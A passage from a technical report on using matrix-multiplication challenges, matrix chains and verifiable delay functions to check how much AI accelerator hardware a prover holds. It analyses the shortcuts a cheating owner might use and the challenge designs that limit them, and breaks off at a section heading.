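A verifier could use cuPOW without a blockchain. It would send a fresh seed at an unpredictable time, let the prover mix the seed into its ordinary products, and count the winning tiles over a fixed period. This test would be much faster than the matrix puzzle because each tile is a separate ticket, whereas in the puzzle each product is a single ticket. With tiles of 64 × 64, a product of size 32,768 contains 262,144 tickets. If one ticket in 262,144 wins, an H100 at its peak 8-bit rate produces a winning tile about once every 36 milliseconds. It would take about eight seconds to collect the 217 wins needed to tell it from a chip at 80% speed, compared with 4.4 hours in the earlier example. The prover would send 0.9 gigabytes of openings for these wins, and one processor core could check them in about 17 seconds. A tile with shorter sums takes less work, so the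 verifier would have to fix the length of the sums or adjust the odds of winning to match it.

This count is an estimate of how much matrix multiplication the prover did with the seed. A low count doesn't show that a chip is missing, since the chip may have been idle, generating text in small batches or working in floating point. The test needs no extra computation while the chip has suitable work, but at other times an owner who wants to prove full capacity has to run dummy matrix multiplications.

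A high hash rate doesn't identify the type of chip. Pearl's 24 exahashes a second could come from 320,000 RTX 3090s or from about 34,000 to 48,000 H100s, based on Basu's figure of 500–700 trillion hashes a second for an H100. Basu had to guess the GPU models of the 8,012 workers from their hash rates, and warns that an RTX 4090 running at a reduced clock rate looks the same as an RTX 5080.

It also does not show that a single device did the work. By the same figures, seven to nine RTX 3090s together produce wins at about the rate of one H100. A mining pool already combines the work of thousands of machines in different places, and the winning tile looks the same whichever machine computed it.

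## Shortcuts to a correct product

A correct product looks the same whichever method produced it, so the time bound depends on the least work that gives the right answer. The estimates so far have mostly assumed the schoolbook method at one precision. Even with a single chip, a prover can sometimes do better. (Except where a source is named, the calculations and attacks in this section are the author's own.)

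### What theory rules out

No one has proved that matrix multiplication needs close to n³ operations. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that the number of operations can approach as the matrices grow. Strassen's 1969 method lowered the known upper bound on the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later methods lowered it to 2.371177. The best proved lower bound on the number of operations was a constant times n². In November 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

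Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for every size n of at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, for any general formula for the product. (The computer check covers the exponent but not the factor of 1/2.) For n = 32,768 the minimum is about 7.2 billion, while the schoolbook method uses 35 trillion multiplications, about 4,900 times as many. An H100 could do 7.2 billion multiplications in 15 microseconds, but it needs 1.3 milliseconds just to read A and B from memory. A deadline based on this minimum would therefore rule out almost nothing. The minimum also applies only to exact formulas that work for all matrices, so it doesn't constrain a prover that exploits rounding or a pattern in the inputs.

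The methods that approach 9/4 are no threat to a deadline either. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit one. It obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, and can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is about 2.37 for c = 10 and approaches 9/4 only as c grows without limit. The polynomials also have many variables. With c = 10 and ten variables, a single step involves ten billion polynomial products, about nine times the number of entries in a matrix of size 32,768. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning it is worthwhile only at sizes nobody will ever use.

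The verifier therefore has to base the time bound on the best known practical method, and accept that someone may find a better one.

### Seven products instead of eight

Strassen's method is the best-known practical shortcut. It cuts each matrix into four blocks of half the size. The schoolbook method then multiplies eight pairs of blocks, but Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For the matrices used earlier, A = (1, 2; 3, 4) and B = (5, 6; 7, 8), each block is a single number:

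| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M<sub>1</sub> | (a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>22</sub>)(b<sub>11</sub> + b<sub>22</sub>) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| M<sub>2</sub> | (a<sub>21</sub> + a<sub>22</sub>)b<sub>11</sub> | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| M<sub>3</sub> | a<sub>11</sub>(b<sub>12</sub> − b<sub>22</sub>) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| M<sub>4</sub> | a<sub>22</sub>(b<sub>21</sub> − b<sub>11</sub>) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| M<sub>5</sub> | (a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>)b<sub>22</sub> | 3 × 8 = 24 |
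| M<sub>6</sub> | (a<sub>21</sub> − a<sub>11</sub>)(b<sub>11</sub> + b<sub>12</sub>) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| M<sub>7</sub> | (a<sub>12</sub> − a<sub>22</sub>)(b<sub>21</sub> + b<sub>22</sub>) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

The entries of C are then

- c<sub>11</sub> = M<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>4</sub> − M<sub>5</sub> + M<sub>7</sub> = 19
- c<sub>12</sub> = M<sub>3</sub> + M<sub>5</sub> = 22
- c<sub>21</sub> = M<sub>2</sub> + M<sub>4</sub> = 43
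- c<sub>22</sub> = M<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>2</sub> + M<sub>3</sub> + M<sub>6</sub> = 50

With larger matrices, the prover can apply the same trick recursively to each of the seven block products. Each level removes at most an eighth of the remaining multiplications. On an H100 at its peak rate, the time for n = 32,768 would fall from 71 milliseconds to 62 after one level, 54 after two and 48 after three, if the additions took no time.

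The 18 block additions take few operations, but each one reads two blocks from memory and writes a third. With 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, one level moves about 42 gigabytes at this size. At the memory speed assumed earlier, this takes an H100 12.5 milliseconds, while avoiding one block multiplication saves only 8.9 milliseconds. A simple program would therefore be slower than the schoolbook method. A better program does the additions inside the chip while loading and storing blocks for the multiplication. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) mentions a GPU implementation that needs no more main memory than ordinary multiplication.

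Strassen's method also loses accuracy in floating point, because the prover has to round sums such as a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>22</sub> before multiplying them. In FP16, one level would raise the residual in Freivalds' check from about 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to about 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, just below the tolerance of 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> used earlier. A second level would probably raise the residual above that tolerance.

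### Measured gains on GPUs

Strassen's method needs fewer operations than standard matrix multiplication from n = 16 upwards. In practice, the matrix size at which CPU and GPU implementations began to benefit ranged from 896 to 20,000, according to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025).

Methods like Strassen's now look more practical than Komargodski and colleagues expected. They considered fast multiplication unlikely to be practical on any imaginable hardware, but *FalconGEMM* (2026) reports speeds up to 17.85% higher than standard libraries. One level of Strassen can increase speed by at most 14.3% (a factor of 8/7), so deeper levels, other schemes or better tuning must account for some of the best result.

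AI systems have found further schemes of this kind. Two levels of Strassen multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a scheme that needs 48, which saves another 2%. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) argues that small schemes like these are the ones that matter in practice. But fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program. *FalconGEMM* was up to 55.61% faster than an implementation of the schemes from AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system.

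AI has also made the ordinary method faster. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a system that uses language models and reinforcement learning to write 16-bit multiplication routines. Across 1,000 configurations on an A100, these routines were on average 11.4% faster than NVIDIA's self-tuning library and 22% faster than PyTorch's standard routine. The routines in *Joule is FLOP* (2026) beat the best of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library by an average of 4.9% on a B200, a Blackwell chip. Searching NVIDIA's libraries exhaustively for 13 to 63 minutes gained only 1.2% over PyTorch's default, so a verifier can't assume a long search has found the fastest routine.

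Tuning cannot push a chip past its peak rate, so a time bound calculated from that rate already allows for perfect tuning. The verifier then only needs to subtract the time that Strassen-like methods could save. cuPOW limits this saving by requiring the prover to hash the running totals of the ordinary block method. Strassen's method produces those totals only if the prover confines it to the small blocks, where it saves little time.

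### Fewer bits per entry

A prover can gain more by computing with fewer bits. On many NVIDIA data-centre chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak rate. Suppose a B200 performs 2.25 quadrillion dense 16-bit operations a second, twice as many with 8-bit numbers and four times as many with 4-bit numbers. At those rates, multiplying two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices would take 31, 16 or 8 milliseconds, respectively.

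Using 8-bit arithmetic could let an older chip pass for a newer one. In *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a B200 running NVIDIA's library reached 1,448 to 1,562 trillion BF16 operations a second. At those rates, it would finish the challenge in 45 to 49 milliseconds. An H100 takes 71 milliseconds in BF16 even at its peak rate, so a deadline of 55 milliseconds (ignoring network delay) would tell the two apart if both used BF16. But with 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 needs only 36 milliseconds at its peak rate, and would meet the deadline at 65% of that rate. If the check accepted an 8-bit result, the owner could sell the B200 and answer with an H100.

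A tolerance set from measurements would reject such a result. The usual 8-bit floating-point format keeps only four significant binary digits. Rounding random 16-bit entries to this format changes each by about 2.4%, and rounding both matrices changes their product by about 3.4%. Rounding to 4 bits changes the product by more than 10%. Alpay and Başaran's measurements lead to tolerances of about 0.06% for FP16 and 0.5% for BF16. (Their FP8 residuals were much smaller than 3.4%, presumably because the matrices were in FP8 to begin with.) A verifier that simply allows "a few per cent" would accept the 8-bit shortcut and the twofold speedup that comes with it.

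The prover also can't save time by correcting the error. It could write each 16-bit entry as the sum of two 8-bit numbers, but it would then need about three 8-bit products, which together take 1.5 times as long as one 16-bit product.

### Integers too wide for the faster units

Integer challenges avoid rounding error, but their entries may also fit exactly into a narrower format, which lets the prover compute the correct product faster. The integer challenges described earlier for the 16-bit floating-point units have this weakness. Their safe limit (nm² < 2<sup>24</sup> for entries up to m) keeps every entry small enough for the 8-bit integer units whenever n is 1,024 or more. At n = 32,768, a B200 could use those units to finish in 16 milliseconds instead of 31. If the entries are only −1, 0 and 1, as an H100's FP8 units would require at n = 8,192, the prover could use the B200's 4-bit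 units and run four times as fast as with 16-bit arithmetic.

One remedy is to base the deadline on the speed of the 8-bit integer units and use their full range, from −128 to 127, for the matrix entries. The 4-bit format FP4 has only 15 distinct values, so two of them can represent at most 225 different numbers, fewer than the 256 required. The prover would therefore have to split each entry into at least three parts. Multiplying every part of A by every part of B takes nine 4-bit matrix products, or 70 milliseconds instead of 16.

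Using the full 8-bit range for entries also blocks Strassen's method. The sum of two entries can be as large as 254 or as small as −256, which doesn't fit in 8 bits. The 16-bit units can handle these sums but run at half the speed, so Strassen's seven products take 1.75 times as long on them as the usual eight take on the 8-bit units. The range doesn't block Strassen's method if the challenge works modulo a small prime, as in the trapdoored exchange with the prime 251. The prover can then reduce every sum to a single byte, so the deadline must allow for Strassen's method.

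Chips such as Blackwell Ultra have little 8-bit integer capacity, so their challenge has to run on the 16-bit units. The safe limit on entry size assumes that all the products in a sum have the same sign. With random signs the products largely cancel, so the verifier can use larger entries. If the input entries are uniform between −180 and 180 and n = 32,768, the entries of C have a standard deviation of about two million. The exact range extends to 16.8 million, which is more than eight standard deviations, so the chance that any of the billion sums leaves the range is below one in a million.

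These entries no longer fit in 8 bits. On a B200, the prover could write each as 2h + l, where l is 0 or 1, and use Karatsuba's method, a standard trick that needs three smaller products instead of four. Two would run on the 8-bit units and one on the 4-bit units, taking 39 milliseconds in total, compared with 31 for the direct product. Strassen's method still works with these entries, since FP16 can hold their sums exactly.

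### High precision from low-precision parts

Asking for higher precision doesn't necessarily keep the prover on slower units. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and a BF16 number has 8, so a prover can write each 32-bit entry as the sum of three BF16 entries. The prover then computes nine BF16 matrix products and adds them in 32 bits to get the result. NVIDIA researchers test this approach in *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) and find that on Blackwell chips it is both faster and more accurate than ordinary 32-bit multiplication.

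If a B200's general-purpose units perform 80 trillion 32-bit operations a second, they take 0.88 seconds to multiply two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices. Computing the result from nine BF16 products on the tensor cores takes 0.28 seconds. A verifier that took the listed 32-bit rate as the chip's limit would therefore set its time bound about three times too high. RepOps would avoid this problem because its fixed order of operations requires rounding that the nine products don't reproduce.

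Splitting numbers into parts also takes time. *Multiple Double Arithmetic on NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2026) describes products with about twice the precision of ordinary 64-bit numbers. The tensor cores multiplied the parts much faster than the general-purpose units computed the product directly. But preparing the inputs and assembling the result took so long that the whole process was significantly slower than the direct computation.

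### Matrices that are quick to multiply

The largest savings come from patterns in the inputs. If A has low rank, the prover can multiply B by A's two thin factors in turn, as in cuPOW's noise removal. For rank 64 and n = 32,768, this takes 256 times fewer operations than the schoolbook method. If A has repeated rows, the prover has to multiply each distinct row by B only once.

A verifier could introduce such patterns by accident while trying to save work:

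- **Shifted rows.** If each row of A is the previous one moved along by one place, the verifier needs only n random numbers. But fast Fourier transforms can multiply such a matrix with hundreds of times fewer operations.
- **The same matrix twice.** If B is A with its rows and columns swapped, the product is symmetric, so the prover computes only half of it.
- **Powers of one matrix.** Raising a matrix to the 1,024th power seems to take 1,023 products, but repeated squaring takes ten.

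A weak random-number generator can be just as bad. A linear congruential generator, a common and very simple type, multiplies the previous number by a constant g, adds another constant and reduces the result modulo a fixed number. If it fills the matrix row by row, the entry in column j equals g<sup>j</sup> times the row's first entry, plus a term that depends only on j. If the challenge uses the same modulus for its arithmetic, the matrix has rank at most 2, and multiplying it by B takes about 6n² operations, about 11,000 times fewer than the schoolbook method. The numbers may pass ordinary randomness tests, but a prover that knows the generator would notice the pattern at once.

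A fresh seed and a cryptographic generator prevent all of these shortcuts. The prover can't choose the matrices or prepare for them, and a random square matrix almost always has full or nearly full rank.

### Reused matrices and batches

If the verifier keeps B and changes only A, the prover can expand B's seed in advance, convert its entries to the best format and compute half of Strassen's input sums. This saves some memory traffic but hardly any multiplication. Lookup tables don't help much either. For 8-bit entries, a table of every possible combination of each pair of rows in B would fill about 70 terabytes and only halve the number of additions.

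Changing only part of A is far more dangerous. If a new challenge keeps B and replaces only 328 of A's 32,768 rows, the prover already has 99% of the answer from the previous challenge. If the verifier instead adds a low-rank matrix to A, the prover can quickly multiply that matrix by B and add the result to the old answer. The verifier should generate both matrices afresh, because reusing B saves it very little.

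A batch of challenges lets the prover expand the next seed while it multiplies the current pair, which largely removes the delays between products. If the challenges share B, the chip can also fetch B fewer times. But neither shortcut reduces the arithmetic, which takes most of the time at this size. In theory, products that share a factor can take less arithmetic together than separately, and Pass's method depends on this. However, no known method reduces the arithmetic by much at practical sizes.

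The way the verifier checks a batch can create a much larger shortcut. Suppose it sends ten matrices A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>10</sub> and one B, and checks only a random combination of the ten products. Because

s<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub>B + … + s<sub>10</sub>A<sub>10</sub>B = (s<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>10</sub>A<sub>10</sub>)B

a prover that knows the multipliers s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>10</sub> can answer with one product instead of ten. The prover must commit to all ten products before it learns the multipliers, and the verifier must check that the combination comes from the committed matrices.

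The table gives the plausible gain from each shortcut at n = 32,768.

| Shortcut | Plausible gain in speed | Design choice that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with exponent near 9/4 | None | None needed |
| Strassen and similar schemes | Up to 14% per level; up to 18% measured | Full-range 8-bit integers, or a deadline that allows for it |
| Better-tuned routines | 5–22% over standard software | Time bound based on the peak rate |
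| Rounding 16-bit inputs to 8 or 4 bits | 2 or 4 times | Exact integers, or a tolerance well below 3% |
| Small integers on narrower units | 2 times; 4 times for −1, 0 and 1 | Entries too wide for any faster unit |
| 32-bit results from BF16 parts | About 3 times on a B200 | Time bound based on the tensor cores |
| Low-rank or patterned matrices | 2 to 11,000 times | Fresh seed and a cryptographic generator |
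| Preparing for a reused B | Small | Two new matrices each time |
| Reusing an earlier product | 100 times if 1% of the rows change | Two new matrices each time |
| Combining a batch that shares B | 10 times for ten products | Commitment to every product before the verifier picks the multipliers |

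## Splitting the work across machines, and chaining to prevent it

A prover with several chips doesn't need any of these shortcuts, because it can divide the arithmetic among them. A deadline set for one strong chip may then let a group of weaker ones pass. (Except where a source is named, the calculations and attacks in this section are the author's own.)

### One product, many chips

Each entry of C depends on one row of A and one column of B, so different machines can compute different parts of C without exchanging data. Suppose eight helper machines split a 32,768 × 32,768 product into a grid two parts high and four wide. Each helper expands the seed into the 16,384 rows of A and 8,192 columns of B it needs, multiplies them and hashes its part of C. It then sends 16 kilobytes of hashes to one machine, which combines the hashes from all eight helpers into the Merkle root. If the verifier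 later asks for an entry, the helper that computed it opens the block containing that entry.

The helpers duplicate only the work of expanding the seed. Each helper generates just the rows and columns it needs, as in a spot check. These make up three-eighths of the matrix entries, compared with one-eighth if the helpers could split the expansion evenly without overlap.

Eight chips, each with an eighth of an H100's speed, therefore need about 71 milliseconds for the multiplication, the same as one H100. An owner could sell the H100 and leave eight old chips at the registered address. If the root arrives within 80 milliseconds, the verifier learns that the prover's chips together performed at least about 880 trillion operations a second, assuming the schoolbook method, but not how many chips there were.

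### Feeding each product into the next

The verifier can ask for a chain, in which each product depends on the one before. How well this keeps the work on one chip depends on what each step passes to the next.

If a hash of each product seeds the next pair of matrices, the helpers can't work on different products at the same time, but they can still split each product. Two helpers that compute the top and bottom halves of C only have to swap one 32-byte hash each before the next step. At n = 32,768, splitting the work between two H100s saves 36 milliseconds a step, so it would still be faster even if each message took 10 milliseconds to arrive. The split saves less time on smaller matrices, so distance matters more. At n = 2,048 it saves at most 8.7 microseconds. Light travels 2.6 kilometres in that time, so chips farther apart than that can't gain from splitting, though chips in the same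 building might.

The chain can instead carry the whole matrix forward. Let X be the current matrix, or *state*, and let each step multiply it from the left by a matrix A generated from the seed. Each column of AX depends only on A and the same column of X, so two helpers can each take half the columns and run the entire chain without exchanging data until the end. Applying a function to each entry between steps doesn't change this.

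If the steps alternate between AX and XB, the helpers have to communicate, because computing AX requires complete columns of X and computing XB requires complete rows. With two helpers, each holds half the columns after an AX step and needs half the rows for the XB step that follows. Each helper therefore keeps one quarter of the matrix, sends another quarter to its partner and receives a quarter in return. They repeat this exchange after every later step.

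### What the exchange costs

For example, two H100s might each run 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and be joined by a link that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second each way. One step takes 2n³ operations on a single chip. Splitting it between the two halves that to n³ for each chip, but each chip has to send n²/4 entries, or n²/2 bytes.

At n = 8,192, the split saves 0.56 milliseconds and the exchange takes 0.67, so two chips are slower than one. At n = 32,768, the split saves 36 milliseconds and the exchange takes 11. The saving equals the exchange time at about n = 9,900. Using 8-bit entries doesn't change this break-even size, because it halves the data and doubles the H100's arithmetic rate.

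Links inside a server are much faster. If NVIDIA's NVLink carries 450 gigabytes a second each way between two H100s, the exchange takes 0.07 milliseconds at n = 8,192 and 1.2 milliseconds at n = 32,768. Two chips then finish sooner than one whenever n is above about 1,100, a size at which the matrices are too small to keep an H100 busy.

The prover can also overlap transfer with computing. A chip can send finished blocks while it computes others, and start the next step with the quarter it already holds. At best, a step then takes as long as the slower of the two activities. At n = 8,192 the slower activity is the transfer, which takes 0.67 milliseconds. One chip working alone needs 1.11 milliseconds, so splitting the work is now faster. Full overlap lowers the matrix size at which two networked chips match one to about 4,900.

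Adding chips helps as well, because each one holds less of the matrix and sends less. With P chips, each sends 2n²(P − 1)/P² bytes a step. If each chip performs R operations and sends W bytes a second, the group beats one chip, even without overlap, when

n > R/(PW)

This is about 2,500 for eight H100s on 400-gigabit links. The table gives the time for one step, assuming every chip can use its full link speed and generating A and B takes no time.

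| Chips and links | n = 8,192 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1.11 ms | 71 ms |
| Two, 400 Gbit/s | 1.23 ms | 46 ms |
| Two, 400 Gbit/s, full overlap | 0.67 ms | 36 ms |
| Two, same server | 0.63 ms | 37 ms |
| Eight, 400 Gbit/s | 0.43 ms | 14 ms |
| Eight, same server | 0.17 ms | 9.4 ms |

The eight old cards together only match an H100's arithmetic speed, so the exchange can only make them slower than the H100. On 400-gigabit links without overlap, they are 26% slower at n = 8,192 and 7% slower at n = 32,768. Overlap could hide most of that delay. On 10-gigabit links, the exchange takes most of the time, and a step at n = 8,192 takes 13 milliseconds, nearly twelve times as long as on the H100. The chain is therefore quite good at excluding chips on slow links, including chips scattered across cities. It does little to exclude chips in one rack, and it doesn't prevent someone from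 sending the whole chain to a single H100 elsewhere.

A verifier could force the chips to exchange more data by having them multiply the state by itself, so that neither factor comes from a seed. In the simplest split, each of two chips then needs the other's entire half of the matrix at every step. This doubles the traffic and raises the break-even size on 400-gigabit links to about 19,800, or 9,900 if communication fully overlaps with computation.

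Large groups would still gain from splitting the work, because even the exchange they cannot avoid gets quicker as the group grows. *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds* (2012) proves that if P processors use the schoolbook method, share the work evenly and start with one copy of the inputs, each must exchange at least a constant times n²/P<sup>2/3</sup> numbers. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (2022) finds the exact constants and an algorithm that reaches this minimum. With eight times as many chips, the minimum per chip falls to a quarter.

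### Why the steps must be non-linear

If the steps are only multiplications, the alternating chain falls apart. After three left and three right steps the state is

A<sub>3</sub>A<sub>2</sub>A<sub>1</sub>XB<sub>1</sub>B<sub>2</sub>B<sub>3</sub>

One chip can multiply the A's while another multiplies X by the B's, and they need to exchange data only once, at the end. With more chips, the prover can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on. A product of 1,024 matrices then takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 steps, with no extra multiplications.

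Reducing every entry modulo 251 doesn't prevent this, because the grouping works in modular arithmetic too. This is a problem for the chains described earlier, whose sum-check proof took little compute because the modular reduction needed no proof. The proof can still show that a long product is correct, but not that anyone computed it step by step.

The remedy is to apply a non-linear function between products. For example, the prover could reduce each entry modulo 251, then replace it with a value from a fixed scrambled table. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that two linear steps combine into one linear step, but two non-linear steps generally combine into a more complicated function.

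Some non-linear chains can still run in parallel. The prover guesses all the states, replaces every step with a linear approximation around the guess, solves the resulting linear chain in parallel, and repeats with the improved guess. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is worthwhile. If small disturbances die away as the chain runs, the method needs time proportional to at most (log T)² for T steps. If disturbances grow exponentially, as in a chaotic system, it converges too slowly to be useful.

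A scrambled table makes the matrix chain chaotic. Changing one entry changes nearly the whole column after a left step, and nearly the whole matrix after the next right step. The table also has no meaningful slope, so it has no sensible linear approximation. Even with a smoother function, the method would take a lot of computation here, because each column would get its own approximation. Combining two left steps would then take n matrix products, one per column, instead of a single product for all of them. This does not rule out other shortcuts.

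### Checking a chain

Spot checks need more care for a chain than for a single product. Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps and the prover has two groups of chips. The prover could fill state 500 with random numbers and run both halves of the chain at once, finishing in half the time. Only the step that should have produced state 500 would be wrong, and a verifier that opened 44 entries from randomly chosen steps would miss it about 96% of the time.

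The verifier therefore has to check every link. The prover commits to each state with a Merkle root and sends all the roots by the deadline. For each link, the verifier picks a random entry of the new state, asks for the row or column of the old state that the entry depends on, generates the matching part of A or B from the seed, and recomputes the entry. A made-up state matches the correct one in about one entry in 251, so checking one entry per link detects it with over 99% probability. Together, the verifier's 1,000 checks also detect a prover that skips 1% of the entries in every state.

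At n = 8,192, with one byte per entry and blocks of 32 × 32, each opening takes about 260 kilobytes, so the whole chain takes about 260 megabytes. Opening an entry of a single product takes only five kilobytes, but a 10-gigabit link can still send the data for the whole chain in a fifth of a second.

To test every entry, the verifier can fetch all the states after the deadline and run Freivalds' check on each link. The check needs the matrix product, which the verifier can recover by undoing the table lookup if no two inputs in the table give the same output. The 1,000 states fill 67 gigabytes and take 54 seconds to transfer. Running one round of the check on every link takes about 40 seconds in total on a processor core that does ten billion operations a second. A proof system could replace the transfer, but it would have to prove 67 billion table lookups.

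The verifier should also accept only one answer at each step, because extra valid answers may let a prover skip the sequential work. Peikert and Tang (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*, broke the security assumption behind a chain that Lai and Malavolta proposed in 2023. Each step of the chain writes a vector of numbers in binary, which is non-linear, and multiplies the bits by a fixed random matrix. An honest prover's solution contains only zeros and ones, but the security proof assumed that even solutions with much larger entries take a long sequential computation. Peikert and Tang found such solutions in a number of sequential steps that barely grows with the chain's length. Their attack also broke two slight variants of the protocol, but not the original. They know of no comparable attack if the entries must be as small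 as the honest ones.

*Papercraft* (Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same chain, with a proof system that can show that the entries are bits. In the best experiments, the verifier took seven seconds to check a computation that ran for over six minutes, but producing the proof took about four hours. A floating-point matrix chain with a rounding tolerance would carry a similar risk to the one Peikert and Tang exposed, so exact integers are the safer choice.

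### Repeated squaring

A matrix chain limits splitting only because moving data takes time. A *verifiable delay function* is meant to set a stronger limit. *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* (Boneh, Bünz and Fisch) defines it as a function that takes a prescribed time to compute, even on a parallel computer, and has exactly one valid output for each input, which can be checked quickly.

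The best-known example squares a number again and again modulo N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. After T squarings of a starting number g, the result is

y = g<sup>2<sup>T</sup></sup> mod N

Jane Street's *really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* reproduces a small example with N = 253, g = 2 and T = 10. The successive squares modulo N are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, so y = 71. Each squaring needs the previous result, so two machines can't compute different squarings at the same time.

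Anyone who knows that 253 is 11 × 23 can skip most of the work. Exponents then repeat with period 10 × 22 = 220, so 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 shrinks to 144, and 2<sup>144</sup> is also 71 modulo 253. A verifier that chooses N itself can keep the primes and check any answer this way. Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, gave a proof for verifiers that don't know them. In the example, it runs as follows:

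1. The prover sends y = 71.
2. The verifier picks a random prime, say 7.
3. The prover divides 1,024 by 7, which gives 146 with remainder 2, and sends π = 2<sup>146</sup> mod 253 = 31.
4. The verifier works out the remainder for itself and confirms that 31<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> equals 71 modulo 253.

The check works because 7 × 146 + 2 = 1,024. The order of the messages also matters, because a prover that knew the prime would be 7 could choose π = 2, compute 2<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> = 512, or 6 modulo 253, and falsely present 6 as the answer. If the prover derives the prime from a hash instead, Boneh and colleagues show that the verifier must square the number of possible primes, because otherwise the prover can keep retrying until a false proof passes.

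The proof is a single number, and the verifier's work hardly grows with T. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026) reports timings for a program that uses Wesolowski's proof. On an Apple M4, a million steps took 7.0 seconds and the check took 12 milliseconds.

### A firmer bound on the wrong hardware

There is much better evidence that repeated squaring is sequential than there is for any matrix chain. According to Boneh and colleagues, Rotem and Segev proved that speeding it up with general ring operations alone is equivalent to factoring N. A thousand machines therefore shouldn't finish a long chain of squarings much sooner than one machine of the same speed. To turn this minimum number of steps, T, into a minimum time, Yesmukhanov and Tlessova divide it by ρ, the fastest step rate the verifier thinks any adversary can reach.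 They stress that cryptography doesn't supply ρ, and that an answer that arrives on time could still have been outsourced or come from a faster machine than the verifier allowed for.

Estimating ρ has proved difficult. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number and expected it to last 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot solved it in three and a half years on an ordinary Intel processor. A team called Cryptophage took about two months with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire. That works out at roughly 1.4 microseconds a squaring for Fabrot and 65 nanoseconds for Cryptophage, which was about 21 times faster. Abadi, Ristea and colleagues (2023) cite the puzzle as a warning that solvers' future speed is hard to predict.

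A later contest used 1,024-bit numbers. Its first round cut the time per squaring from 50 to 28.6 nanoseconds, according to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019), and Jane Street reports 25.2 nanoseconds for the fastest later design. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) gives a factor of ten as a reasonable estimate of an adversary's advantage over commercial hardware, based on overclocking records. Cryptophage's lead over Fabrot was twice that, so ten looks too low if the honest party uses an ordinary processor.

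Mathematics gives little help in setting an upper limit on squaring speed. In *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring*, Wesolowski and Williams (2020) proved that a circuit for squaring 2,048-bit numbers needs at least 12 logic gates in a row. Assuming ten picoseconds per gate, 12 gates take 0.12 nanoseconds, less than 1/500 of Cryptophage's time.

Other delay functions have fared worse. MinRoot, which Ethereum's developers planned to use, repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a 256-bit prime. Its designers assumed that each root needs about 256 multiplications in sequence. But the root of a product is the product of the roots, so a prover can look for a multiple of the number that splits into small factors, then combine the precomputed roots of those factors. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* that this cuts the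 delay by a factor of 3.7 with about 34 million parallel processors, and by a factor of up to 42 with far more. They doubt the attack is practical yet, but it led to a pause in the plans to use MinRoot, for which a company had already built a chip.

The larger problem with squaring as a test of AI hardware is that it doesn't use the tensor cores, and neither does the delay-function probe of Monfared and colleagues. The fastest squaring machines in these contests weren't AI accelerators. Jane Street notes that a $5,000 FPGA card rents for less than $3 an hour, and an owner with such a card and no accelerator could probably meet any squaring deadline that an H100 can.

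## How tight the deadline can be

Unlike repeated squaring, a chain of matrix products tests the tensor cores, but its deadline has to come from the speeds that real chips reach. (Except where a source is named, the calculations in this section are the author's own.)

An honest prover spends time expanding the seed into matrices, multiplying them, hashing the results and exchanging messages with the verifier. Some honest chips take longer than others, so the verifier must decide how slow a chip to accept. The *tightness* of a challenge is the longest honest time the verifier should accept, divided by the shortest time a prover with less hardware could achieve. If the tightness is below 1, any deadline between the two times passes the honest chips that should be accepted and fails the weaker hardware. If it is 1 or more, no deadline can do both.

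The verifier needs measured speeds to estimate how long honest chips will take. For a cheater, it should assume the weaker chip's peak rate plus the gain from methods like Strassen's, because the cheater may have better software and cooling than anyone has tested.

### The speed chips reach

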